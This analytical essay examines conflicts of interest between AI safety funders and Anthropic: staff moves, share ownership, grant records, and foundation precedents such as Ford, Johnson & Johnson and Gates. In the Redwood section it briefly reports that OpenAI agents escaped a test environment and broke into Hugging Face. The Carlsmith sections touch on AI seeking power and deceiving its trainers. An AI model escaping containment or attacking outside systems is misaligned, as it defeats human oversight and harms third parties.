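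Muehlhauser stayed at Open Philanthropy, where he led grantmaking on AI governance and policy, while serving on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* announced that Muehlhauser was stepping down "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy". He has explained that the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

Some observers thought he had given up the more important role, since Open Philanthropy could have found another grantmaker with similar views. But he might not have kept the board seat for long, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to gain the power to fill it that July. Leaving the board also removed an easy objection to every policy grant he recommended afterwards.

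### Two explanations for the revolving door

Critics of these moves worry mainly that the prospect of a job at an AI company influences grantmakers' decisions before they leave. A grantmaker who hopes to work at Anthropic one day has a reason not to annoy it. She might turn down a group that campaigns against the company, or pass over an evaluator who is likely to embarrass it. This can happen without anyone at Anthropic offering her anything, and she may not notice that she is favoring the company.

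The difference in pay could make this worse. Open Philanthropy advertised jobs for technical safety grantmakers at about $126,000 to $287,000 a year. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers around $550,000, nearly twice the top of that range. Much of the pay at frontier companies is in shares, which can grow in value and which a charity doesn't have to offer.

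The other explanation is that very few people understand AI safety, and funders and companies both need them. Someone who can judge a proposal for alignment research can probably also help a company do that research. If such people also think AI will be dangerous within a few years, they will work wherever they expect to be most useful, and may change their minds about where that is.

Open Philanthropy's history supports this. In 2021 all three people who ran its technical AI safety grantmaking, Beckstead, Olsson and Daniel Dewey, left for other roles. *New roles on my team*, a 2023 post by a later head of that work, describes what followed. For a while nobody was in overall charge. Karnofsky handled the larger grants and a colleague, Asya Bergal, the smaller ones. The new head began making grants in late 2022 and was soon fully occupied with rescuing groups that had lost money promised by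 the FTX Future Fund. By 2023 the programme was recommending about $25 million a year, and its head thought more staff could easily double that.

This scarcity of qualified people makes the moves less suspicious but conflicts of interest harder to avoid. In the interim, Karnofsky personally handled Open Philanthropy's larger technical safety grants, including funding for Redwood Research, soon after his wife and her brother helped found an AI company. With a larger qualified staff, Open Philanthropy could have given that job to someone with no relatives in the industry.

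Research on other revolving doors suggests that the hope of a future job can make officials either more lenient or stricter. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US patent examiners, who decide whether inventions qualify for patents, were more lenient to firms that later hired them. If grantmakers behave similarly, their decisions should favour the companies they later join. deHaan and co-authors found signs that lawyers enforcing US securities law were tougher if they later left for private practice. Winning hard cases shows future employers a lawyer's skill, so ambition can make lawyers stricter.

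The two findings are compatible if employers in the two fields reward different things. A firm that wants patents benefits from a lenient examiner, while a law firm wants a formidable lawyer. AI companies plausibly resemble the law firm when they hire for technical safety work, since a grantmaker who funds good research and spots bad research is showing the skill they need. They may resemble the patent applicant when they hire for policy work. A company probably has less use for someone who funded a campaign to stop it from training its next model, even if she chose the campaigners well. The worry about future jobs is therefore more serious for policy grants than for technical ones.

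Anthropic hired Carlsmith even though he had written long public reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them. His reputation for worrying about AI clearly didn't count against him, but his hiring is weak evidence of how the company would treat someone who had funded its opponents.

Grantmakers would also be harder to study in this way than regulators. A patent examiner rules directly on a firm's application, whereas most safety grants go to third parties, so a grantmaker could usually favour a company only indirectly. Researchers can compare an examiner's many similar decisions, but safety grants are fewer and more varied, and funders seldom publish the applications they reject. A grantmaker who went easy on a future employer could do less harm than a regulator, because she can't block a product or fine anyone, but outsiders would find it harder to catch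 her.

### Karnofsky's route to Anthropic

Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. By the following spring he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, his April 2024 announcement, he said people were confused about how involved he was. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if his role in its funding decisions were less ambiguous, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company. He also wanted to get away from the power philanthropists have over people who need money.

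This was a sensible reason to leave, but he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being", and directors help oversee the people who make the grants. The announcement gave no end date for that role. If he was still a director when he joined Anthropic nine months later, he was helping to govern the field's largest funder while working for one of the companies its grantees were studying.

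One reader thought the move to Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank, made the conflict more alarming, because Karnofsky might now influence national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten people who would personally lose the most from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would sell the shares. Karnofsky answered that the shares were his wife's and the decision was hers. He added that they carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also doubted that giving them up would make much difference, because he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company whose president was his wife.

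He added that he had said publicly that, if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development, and that almost everything he advocated would probably lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all. He said people would have to judge his arguments on their merits and decide how much to discount them. That is about as frank as anyone in his position has been, but the sums are very large. According to Transformer, Forbes estimated in early 2026 that each Anthropic co-founder held about 1.8% of the company. That stake would be worth about $6.8 billion at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each with about $1.4 billion.

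Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. Fortune (2025) reported the hire the next month, after he updated his LinkedIn profile and a spokesperson confirmed it.

When Karnofsky explained the decision to 80,000 Hours that July, he first discussed his marriage, then gave a reason that applies to few other people. He argued that a nonprofit can't offer its staff the most advanced models but can offer neutrality. He couldn't be neutral, because people would see him as tied to Anthropic wherever he worked, "and rightly so". Since he already faced many of the drawbacks of working there, he thought he might as well have the benefits. He did not think that everyone who cared about AI safety should join Anthropic, and he praised the work of outside groups.

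The argument has some force. If he had joined an outside evaluator instead, his presence would have weakened its claim to independence, whereas at Anthropic his loyalties are obvious. But taking the job could still make his conflict of interest worse. As an employee he has a manager, confidential information and colleagues whose good opinion he will want, not all of which he had when his only formal tie was his wife's job. It is also harder for an employee than for a think tank scholar to criticise a company in public.

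Holden Karnofsky, a former funder, told 80,000 Hours that he reported to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and advised the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Much of that work was deciding what should change in the Responsible Scaling Policy. He also worked out which dangers Anthropic should plan for and helped set its security priorities. According to Transformer, he then led the development of the version of the policy that Anthropic published in February 2026, which dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. No one has documented as direct an effect on OpenAI's policy from his four years on its board.

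When Karnofsky moved to Carnegie in 2024, he described his work as designing a framework in which developers would commit in advance to have protections ready, or to pause until they did. By July 2025 he was putting more weight on circumstances. He said that if he were running an AI company and saw concrete signs that a powerful system was malign, he would want no part in it. If the evidence was unclear, his main question was what a pause would accomplish. He said other companies might stop too, or governments might act, but people might also just laugh at the "safety doomers" and keep racing. He would not name a capability at which he would stop.

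A critic can say that he became more flexible about pausing after he joined a company that would lose money from a pause. He could reply that he had learned more about how competitors would respond, and he stressed that he was speaking for himself, not Anthropic. Someone who has changed employers usually can't prove, even to himself, whether the new job or new information changed his view.

### Carlsmith's reasons and his doubts

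Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published on 3 November 2025, just after he left, is the fullest account of a move between a funder and an AI company. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly researching how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. This research informed the organisation's strategy. He planned to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and he now works on it, according to Forethought's page about him.

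He thought this might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident. The instructions that companies give to AI systems may matter more as those systems do more of the world's work, and his background in philosophy suited the task. He also wanted to see how well his ideas about alignment worked in practice. He acknowledged a good argument that the job was less important than it looked. Most of the risk of AI systems seizing power probably comes from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those.

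Carlsmith then considered the objections to safety-minded people working at AI companies. Some people think Anthropic does more harm than good by intensifying the race. He thought Anthropic was probably good on balance, because frontier companies can do useful things that nobody else can, but he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also thought someone could do good work inside a harmful company, so the company's overall effect didn't by itself determine whether someone should work there.

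Carlsmith had a weaker answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and he accepted that he was adding to the problem. This concentration could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company, and it leaves fewer skilled people for governments and nonprofits. A safety funder has particular reason to mind, because it may spend years paying people to learn a subject before a company with much more money hires them away.

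Before he started, Carlsmith and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing specifically about his work there. He could publish anything else, including on AI, as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself, though he planned to keep the communications team informed. The agreement is a useful protection, but Carlsmith pointed out that colleagues can discourage candour without any rule. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wanted.

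He also didn't want people to take his move as an endorsement. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he didn't think any company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than humans. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would let these companies try yet. He thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

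One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called this "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of convoluted reasoning. The reader thought Carlsmith could do more good by working towards an international treaty, as a lobbyist or diplomat. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were. That seems right, because someone can consistently believe that no company should be building these systems and that, since several are, he should help one of them do it less badly. This argument depends heavily on how much one employee can change, and Carlsmith was wary of plans that relied on Anthropic making crippling sacrifices.

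### Whether safety staff should own shares

The sharpest exchange came on LessWrong, where Carlsmith posted the same essay. One reader thought that anyone with a job like his should, as a basic precaution, make sure they wouldn't personally lose a fortune if they concluded that further training was unsafe.

An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company answered that he had argued internally for things that would cost it money, and could barely remember thinking about his shares while doing so. He thought that friendships, the status of his job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased him far more. Another reader objected that people are often unaware of what influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

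Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing shares would do much to remove it. But he thought the money was too much to turn down casually. He could give some of it away, and he said he also wanted security, freedom later in his career and help for his family. He decided to accept the shares "for now" and reconsider as his role changed.

He also warned that if companies expect only their safety staff to give up shares, safety jobs will pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers will choose the better-paid work. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. This would be a fairly cheap way to remove the conflict for the people who assess whether a model is dangerous, although executives would still own shares and usually make the final decision. One reader saw an advantage in letting safety staff keep their shares,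 because employees might listen more to a colleague whose own advice could lose him money.

### Waiting periods and notice of job talks

None of the moves in the table seems to have involved a cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving a post during which someone can't take certain jobs. Carlsmith planned to start at Anthropic about two weeks after leaving Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky spent nine months at Carnegie between the two, but neither he nor Open Philanthropy described this as a waiting period, and he started there while still on Open Philanthropy's board.

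A long wait would weaken the temptation to please a future employer by making the reward slower and less certain. But it would also keep a skilled person out of safety work for a year, which is a serious loss to anyone who believes the next few years will decide whether AI goes well. The case for a wait is strongest for staff who choose policy grants and weakest for people like Carlsmith, who mostly did research.

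A duty to report job talks would be much less burdensome. A grantmaker would tell her manager as soon as she began serious discussions with a company, and somebody else would handle any grant that affected it. Carlsmith was almost certainly negotiating with Anthropic before he left Open Philanthropy, since he announced the job three days after his last day and had already settled his publishing terms. He showed the announcement to both organisations before publishing it, but did not say in it when he had first told Open Philanthropy about the talks or whether he had stepped back from any work because of them.

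Neither measure helps when someone has both roles at once, as Muehlhauser did. Nor would they help with an AI company employee who assesses applications for a safety fund, because his employer would have an interest in the decisions for as long as he did both. The fund would have to keep him away from grants to anyone who evaluates, criticises or lobbies his employer. In AI safety, that could exclude him from much of the work, including some of the grants where his advice would be most valuable.

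## Did the ties change which grants were made?

A tie to Anthropic could affect a funder's grants without anyone at the company asking for anything. If shares or family loyalties influence its grants, groups that criticise Anthropic, or that want to halt development of more powerful AI, should get less than comparable groups. They should also get less than critics of OpenAI, since bad publicity for OpenAI may help Anthropic, its closest rival. If the ties make no difference, grants should follow the funder's published strategy, and a critic of Anthropic should do about as well as an equally capable critic of OpenAI.

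Coefficient Giving's funding strategy and a bias towards Anthropic would often lead to the same grants. Its published plans for AI emphasise technical safety research, security and training people for the field. A protest group would probably get little under those plans even if Coefficient had no ties to Anthropic, so a refusal would be poor evidence of bias. A large grant to a group whose success would hurt Anthropic is more informative, because bias would make such a grant less likely.

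### Coefficient's money and the Redwood grant

Since 2023, Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy) has made large AI grants to research groups. These include $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford University and $3 million in February 2025 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research institute, according to Open Philanthropy's grant list. Much smaller grants paid for a dashboard on AI's biological capabilities and prizes at a hackathon. All these grants fit the published strategy, and none would obviously help or hurt Anthropic.

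Redwood Research has received much more. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million when Redwood was new, then $10.7 million over 18 months, and later another $5.3 million. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, more than the earlier grants combined.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, Redwood and METR, to investigate. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, according to The Stanford Review.

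The $36 million grant is weak evidence of whether Coefficient favours Anthropic, because a funder that cares about alignment research would have made it and a funder that favours Anthropic might have too. Someone who suspects Coefficient of serving Anthropic could say that money linked to Anthropic paid for an investigation of its main rival, but Open Philanthropy had begun funding Redwood about five years before the attack, and OpenAI chose its own investigators.

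A better test would be how Coefficient responds when a grantee that has embarrassed Anthropic asks for more money. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, may provide one. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totalling $2.1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*. Palisade has released interviews with current and former AI company employees about the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, wrote that most such interviews are with former employees because companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current ones from talking. The 2025 grants came before Palisade's interviews, so Coefficient's next decision about Palisade will be better evidence of its tolerance for criticism of Anthropic.

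### Tallinn's grants to people who want a halt

Tallinn's giving is easier to check because the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the grants it recommends by name and amount. By 2026, he also had a stronger personal incentive than Moskovitz because he still owned Anthropic shares worth about $11 billion.

Even so, the fund recommended up to $1,607,000 of Tallinn's money for MIRI in 2025, compared with $54,000 the year before. MIRI's leaders want governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. In 2026 the fund recommended $1,497,000 for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, and $38,000 for PauseAI Deutschland. PauseAI Global's grant was the tenth largest of more than 110 in that round. The fund lists Tallinn and Moskovitz as the donors for that grant, along with two amounts. If the amounts are in the same order as the names,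 Tallinn paid $1,017,000 and Moskovitz paid $480,000.

Critics of Anthropic in particular have also received substantial funding. In 2024 Tallinn gave Mowshowitz an unconditional gift of $200,000. AI Safety Camp, which Remmelt Ellen has helped run, got up to $200,000 in 2025 and $255,000 in 2026. The largest award of the 2026 round, nearly $3.7 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, where much of the harshest criticism of Anthropic appears. Moskovitz seems to have paid about $3 million of that award.

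The fund's method also makes it harder for a donor's preferences to decide a particular grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes it roughly as follows:

1. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, depending on how much the applicant has already received.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
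3. Tallinn specifies how much he values deferring to each recommender.
4. Software simulates many ways of dividing his money among the recommenders and works out the grants.
5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

The process tends to fund an applicant if one recommender is excited about it, even when the others are not. MIRI benefited from this. Three recommenders on what the fund calls its Freedom Track, including Mowshowitz, accounted for $1,561,000 of MIRI's award. The six on the Main Track accounted for only $46,000. (Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, which gave them a conflict of interest of their own.)

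The Freedom Track recommenders directed about $14 million, more than three times the top of the fund's estimate for their track. Tallinn could have held this money back by giving them less weight or by cutting the final amounts, but didn't.

These grants are good evidence against the simplest charge, that Tallinn's shares make him unwilling to fund opposition to the industry. But they cost him very little. His part of the PauseAI Global grant was less than 0.01% of the value of his shares. An investor who thought PauseAI had no chance of success could fund it without expecting to hurt his investments, and would look more independent as a result. Nothing suggests that Tallinn reasons this way, and the grants fit what he and Moskovitz have publicly said about slowing AI down.

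### A small comparison

The table compares awards from one fund, so the selection method is roughly the same throughout. Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026. The amounts include matching pledges, which a donor pays only if the group raises money elsewhere.

| Group | Work | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Argues for a halt | $1,607,000 | None listed |
| PauseAI Global | Campaigns for a pause | None listed | $1,497,000 |
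| AI Lab Watch | Tracks AI companies' safety practices | $371,000 | None listed |
| Encode | Campaigns for AI laws | $516,000 | None listed |
| GovAI | Policy research | $756,000 | $826,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Policy research | $572,000 | $475,000 |

MIRI got more than twice as much as GovAI in 2025, and PauseAI Global got 1.8 times as much as GovAI in 2026. If Tallinn's shares had influenced the grants, MIRI and PauseAI Global should have got less than the two policy institutes.

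The fund's software favoured applicants that agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge, but this doesn't obviously explain why MIRI did better than GovAI. MIRI's award included $1,392,000 that depended on its raising an equal sum by the end of 2025. GovAI also accepted a pledge for most of its award, on harder terms, since it had to raise four dollars for each dollar of Tallinn's.

Encode, whose best-known fight was with OpenAI, got 39% more than AI Lab Watch, which had questioned whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had any power. Someone who suspected Tallinn of protecting Anthropic would expect this. However, Encode had three full-time staff, so its award came to $172,000 for each of them. AI Lab Watch got more per person unless it had more than two full-time staff. The Midas Project, another nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed, got only $31,000 from the fund in 2024,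 so critics of OpenAI haven't consistently received large grants.

MIRI, AI Lab Watch and Encode are all missing from the 2026 list. Tallinn's shares rose enormously in value between the two rounds, but the list doesn't show who applied, so it can't establish that he dropped the three groups for being troublesome. Any of them might have had enough money already, found another donor or missed the deadline.

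The fund's whole budget grew in 2026, so the larger sums that year don't show that it had become more supportive of stopping AI either. MIRI's award was 4.7% of everything the fund recommended in 2025, while the two PauseAI grants together were about 2.4% of the 2026 total.

### Applicants who say they lost out

PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI Global, has complained about both funders. Holly Elmore has accused Coefficient of refusing it money to protect Anthropic, and the group advertised an appeal for money on Manifund with the line "SFF main round did us dirty!", referring to Tallinn's fund. The line is evidence that an applicant felt mistreated, but it includes no details of what the fund had done or why, so it isn't evidence that Tallinn's shares were the reason.

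Tallinn's fund has since supported PauseAI Global, so it doesn't refuse every group that wants a pause. It may have had doubts about the American group's plans, management or tactics. By the fund's own account, an applicant could also go unfunded just because no recommender was excited enough about it. A critic could still suspect that the fund will pay for opposition to AI in general but not for attacks on Anthropic, though the awards to AI Lab Watch and Lightcone seem inconsistent with that.

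Oli, who helped build the fund's selection process, made another complaint in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He said he was generally proud of that work, but guessed that the fund had been "risk averse and opinionated" about the grants it allowed. He was not accusing Tallinn of protecting his investment. But if he is right, a blunt critic of Anthropic might lose funding for being blunt, and to outsiders this would look the same as punishment for criticising Anthropic.

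Rejected groups often have to guess at the funder's reasons, and blaming a conflict of interest is more comfortable than blaming a weak application. But groups that still hope for money have good reason to keep quiet about their suspicions. Public complaints will therefore come disproportionately from groups that have given up on a funder, and the number of complaints is weak evidence of how often groups lose grants because of their criticism.

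### What would settle the question

Honest disagreements about strategy can produce the same pattern of grants as a conflict of interest. A grantmaker who believes that governments will never agree to a halt, or that protests make legislators less willing to listen, might turn down PauseAI US even if Anthropic didn't exist. The same grantmaker might fund Encode, which works through legislation. The Stanford Review reports that Encode helped organise an open letter in July 2026 in which 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to slow down automated AI development.

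Some of the missing data already exist for Tallinn's fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that the recommenders would have made with more money than he provided. The fund also lets recommenders publish the first and final versions of their estimates if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. If Tallinn released the weight he gave each recommender and his final adjustments, researchers could test fairly directly whether, after the recommenders had rated the groups, he moved money away from those that threatened Anthropic.

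Testing this would require Coefficient to open its rejection records. An outside team could pair applications from groups of similar size, experience and type of work, remove the names and score them. If critics of Anthropic got less money than critics of OpenAI with the same scores, that would be strong evidence of bias. The team could also look for changes over time. For example, Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024, and Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their shares in early 2025. If Anthropic's critics started winning grants soon afterwards, with no change in strategy to explain it, the ties would look more likely to have affected earlier decisions.

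There may be too few applications for this to work. Suppose that Coefficient normally accepts 40% of comparable applications, and that bias halves the rate for Anthropic's critics. A study would need about 80 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Coefficient has probably received fewer than 80 serious proposals from critics of Anthropic. If so, the reviewers would have to examine individual refusals closely, using the grantmakers' notes and any log of recusals.

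Rejection records would also miss the groups that never applied and the researchers who softened a report before applying. Funders other than Coefficient can create the same temptation. Tallinn has contributed to the AI Safety Fund alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and an applicant to that fund might hesitate to embarrass any of the four companies. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had ever dropped a project or toned down a criticism because of who might fund their next project.

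## Earlier foundations tied to the industries they tried to reform

Outsiders mostly have to guess how ties to AI companies have affected particular grants, because the ties are recent and many of the relevant records are private. Older foundations have left more evidence. Some received their wealth as shares in the founder's company. Others have invested in companies whose products may harm the people their grants are meant to help, and some reform groups have taken money directly from industry.

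### Founders' shares: Ford and Johnson & Johnson

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, chartered the Ford Foundation in 1936 with a gift of $25,000. A 1935 law had raised taxes on large estates, and according to EBSCO's *Ford Foundation Is Established*, the family created the foundation partly to keep control of the Ford Motor Company. Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests made it the largest foundation in the world. Fortune (2024) describes it as an independent charity, unaffiliated with the company.

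The Ford family kept control of the company by holding the voting shares, while the foundation's shares carried no votes. Time's *Ford Stock for Sale* listed 3,089,908 nonvoting shares at the foundation and 172,645 voting shares belonging to Edsel's widow and children, or about 18 foundation shares for each of theirs.

This left the foundation dependent on one company. Its trustees wanted to diversify, but the New York Stock Exchange would not list nonvoting common shares, and giving votes to the new owners would probably cost the family its control. In November 1955 they announced a compromise. The company would split each of the foundation's shares into 15, and the foundation would sell nearly 7 million voting shares, about 15% of its holding. The family would give up 60% of the votes and keep 40%, according to Time's *The Ford Family Sells*.

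In return, the family got a larger stake in the company. Financial History (2017) quotes the writer E. J. Kahn Jr., who calculated the increase at 1.74 percentage points, a paper gain of nearly $60 million. The other owners' stakes shrank as a result, and the foundation's was by far the largest of these. Edsel's son Henry Ford II had become chairman of the foundation's board in 1950 and also ran the company, so he had an interest on both sides of the deal. The foundation may still have benefited, since voting shares were easier to sell.

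The Ford Foundation sold its remaining Ford shares in stages until 1974. Henry Ford II left the board two years later, and the family and the foundation were estranged for decades, which is some evidence that the foundation had become independent. However, the foundation was not trying to reform the car industry, so its history shows how a foundation can detach itself from a company, but little about how it treats the company's faults before then.

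The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation is a closer match, because it worked on health while much of its wealth was in Johnson & Johnson, which made medicines and other health products. Robert Wood Johnson II, who ran the company, set up the foundation in 1936. During his lifetime it had no staff, its office was at the company's headquarters, and its trustees were company executives he had chosen. When he died in 1968, he left the foundation 10.4 million shares in the company. According to the foundation's *Our History*, it then owned about 21.2% of the company, more than any other shareholder. Johnson expected the foundation to keep the shares indefinitely and fund grants from the dividends.

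The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation later commissioned a historian, Maribel Morey, who spent two years going through its records with a group of staff. They concluded that Johnson made the bequest mainly to preserve his influence over the company, according to the foundation's *How RWJF Is Reckoning with Its History* (2026). The company's leaders then had significant influence on the foundation's board for decades. Leighton Cluff, a former president of the foundation, recalled board members suggesting that it had "a responsibility to maintain the integrity of the company" as well as a charitable purpose.

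The foundation now believes that its grants tended to support powerful interests in medicine, government, business and universities, and to avoid issues that could challenge them. This is the most direct evidence among the precedents here that a tie shaped a foundation's choices. But the inquiry was designed to look for missteps, and the published summary doesn't identify a grant that the board refused or changed to protect Johnson & Johnson. The trustees also relied heavily on advice from elite medical institutions, which could have led to cautious grants even without the shares.

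The foundation's work on smoking shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. It played a leading part in campaigns against tobacco and paid for programmes to help people quit. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) pointed out that Johnson & Johnson was a leading maker of products for quitting smoking and that some people had sat on the boards of both the company and the foundation. But helping smokers quit is also an excellent use of a health foundation's money, so these grants can't show whether the mission or the shares mattered.

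The foundation took more than fifty years to sell its Johnson & Johnson shares. Its 2024 accounts still listed $1.26 billion of them, and its 2025 investment table lists none, according to Pipeline Road (2026). Other foundations have also kept their company shares. Stuckler and colleagues found that the W. K. Kellogg Foundation had $4.1 billion of its roughly $7.6 billion in total assets in the Kellogg cereal and snack company.

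### The American rules of 1969

Congress had cases like these in mind when it passed the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Until then, a business owner could give shares to a foundation, fill its board with trusted colleagues and keep controlling the company through it. The Act required private foundations to give away a minimum amount each year and created special taxes on self-dealing, large business holdings and investments that endanger the charity. The rules on self-dealing and business holdings use the term "disqualified person", roughly an insider, which includes a foundation's large donors and managers, their close family members, and companies they control.

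The tax on self-dealing covers most transactions between a foundation and its insiders. Insiders generally can't buy from the foundation, sell to it or borrow from it, even on fair terms. This prevents a foundation from reducing a large holding by selling the shares back to its founder. A company that counts as an insider can buy back its own shares only if it makes the same offer to all its shareholders, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4943*.

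The cap on business holdings limits a foundation to 20% of a company's voting shares, minus whatever percentage its insiders own. For example, suppose that a founder gives her foundation 15% of a company worth $4 billion. She keeps 10%, and her son owns 3%. If all the shares carry equal votes, the calculation is as follows:

1. The insiders own 10% + 3% = 13%.
2. The foundation may own 20% − 13% = 7%.
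3. It has 15%, so the excess is 8% of the company, worth $320 million.
4. Because the shares were a gift, it has five years to get rid of the excess. The tax authorities can allow five more if the gift was unusually large and hard to sell.
5. If it misses the deadline, it owes 10% of the excess, or $32 million, for each tax year. If it still won't sell, it eventually owes a further 200%, or $640 million.

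The limit rises from 20% to 35% if somebody unconnected with the foundation controls the company, so the foundation in the example could keep a stake of up to 22%. A foundation can always hold up to 2% of a company, however much the foundation's insiders own. The statute, as printed in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, gave foundations that already had large holdings in 1969 between ten and twenty years to reduce them.

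The third tax applies to investments that jeopardise a foundation's charitable purpose. In practice the test is financial prudence, so a health charity can own shares in a polluter if the investment is prudent. Investments made mainly for a charitable purpose are exempt, so long as profit is not a significant aim. A foundation that bought shares in a young AI company to influence its safety work would have to defend the purchase either as prudent or as qualifying for this exemption.

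Individuals and charitable LLCs can own as much of a company as they like because they are not private foundations. The cap does not apply to ordinary public charities either, but in 2006 Congress extended it to donor-advised funds and some organisations that exist to support other charities. In 2018 it exempted businesses that a foundation owns outright, on strict conditions, including that the business pass all its profits to the foundation and operate independently of the donor's family.

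For the AI safety funders, the exemptions matter less than the size of their stakes. Jaan Tallinn's 1.15% of Anthropic would be under the 2% threshold even if he put every share into a private foundation. At the company's May 2026 valuation, 2% was worth $19.3 billion, nearly twice the total assets in Good Ventures' latest available tax filing. The smaller stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit in 2025 is far below the limit, whatever that nonprofit's legal form.

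This is because the cap measures how much of the company the foundation owns, not how much of the foundation's wealth is in the company. It stops a family from running a business through a charity, but a foundation can depend heavily on a company without controlling it. Even the general limit would have allowed the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation to keep most of its 21.2% stake, unless its insiders also owned a large share of the company.

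### Shares in an endowment: Gates and the Rockefellers

In January 2007 the Los Angeles Times published *Dark cloud over good works of Gates Foundation* (Piller, Sanders and Dixon, 2007), an investigation of the foundation's investments. The article started in the Niger Delta, where oil companies burn off unwanted gas in large flares. Residents blamed the smoke for widespread breathing problems, though no definitive study had confirmed this. The foundation had spent $218 million on polio and measles immunisation and research worldwide, including in the delta. It also had $423 million invested in the five oil companies responsible for most of the flares.

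By the newspaper's count, at least $8.7 billion of the foundation's investments, or 41% of its assets excluding government bonds, conflicted with its charitable goals or social philosophy. The second article, *Money clashes with mission* (Piller, 2007), added lenders that had sold expensive mortgages to American homeowners.

The 41% figure is less damning than it looks. The reporters chose which companies to count using the judgements of firms that rate corporate behaviour, and one of those firms objected to 48 of the 100 largest American companies, so almost any broad portfolio would have done badly. Shares in the five oil companies made up only about 1.2% of the $35 billion endowment, although *Questions for Gates Foundation, Nigeria Funds* (2007), a news digest, misreported the findings as showing that oil provided almost half of it. Comparing the $423 million of shares with $218 million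 of grants is also misleading, because the foundation had given the grant money away but still owned the shares, which earned money for future grants.

The Gates Foundation also had nearly $1.5 billion invested in drug companies that critics accused of keeping medicines from poor countries, including $169 million in Abbott Laboratories. A public hospital in Lagos could not afford a new form of Abbott's AIDS drug Kaletra that didn't need refrigeration. A foundation that spends billions on global health can influence governments' views on drug patents, which affect the value of drug companies' shares. Nobody showed that the foundation had softened its own views on patents to protect its investments. Critics quoted in the article thought Bill Gates's tie to Microsoft was more important, because the company that made his fortune also depended on strong intellectual property laws.

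The foundation first said it would review its investments, then announced on 11 January that it expected no change of approach. Its chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, called it "naive" to think that stockholders could affect how companies behave. The Gates Foundation's *Our Investments* (2007) argued that the foundation's expertise was in health, poverty and education, and that rating companies would divert effort from its grants. It added that it was hard to decide where to draw the line, such as whether a company should fail if 1% of its output went into cigarette packets, and that selling a tiny stake to another investor would often go unnoticed.

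These are decent arguments about whether selling would change the companies, but they don't address whether owning the shares might change the foundation. The statement came close to this question in listing two exceptions to the policy: the foundation would not own companies whose profits came mainly from conduct that Bill and Melinda Gates found egregious, such as tobacco firms, or shares that would create a conflict of interest for either of them. The statement did not extend the second exception to conflicts between the endowment and the foundation's own programmes.

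The Gates Foundation relied on separating its investments from its grantmaking. Its investment managers paid no attention to the grants, and it was moving its endowment into a separate trust. This arrangement could stop a programme officer from interfering with investments, but the trust's two trustees, Bill and Melinda Gates, also led the foundation, so the two people with the most power had authority over both the grants and the investments.

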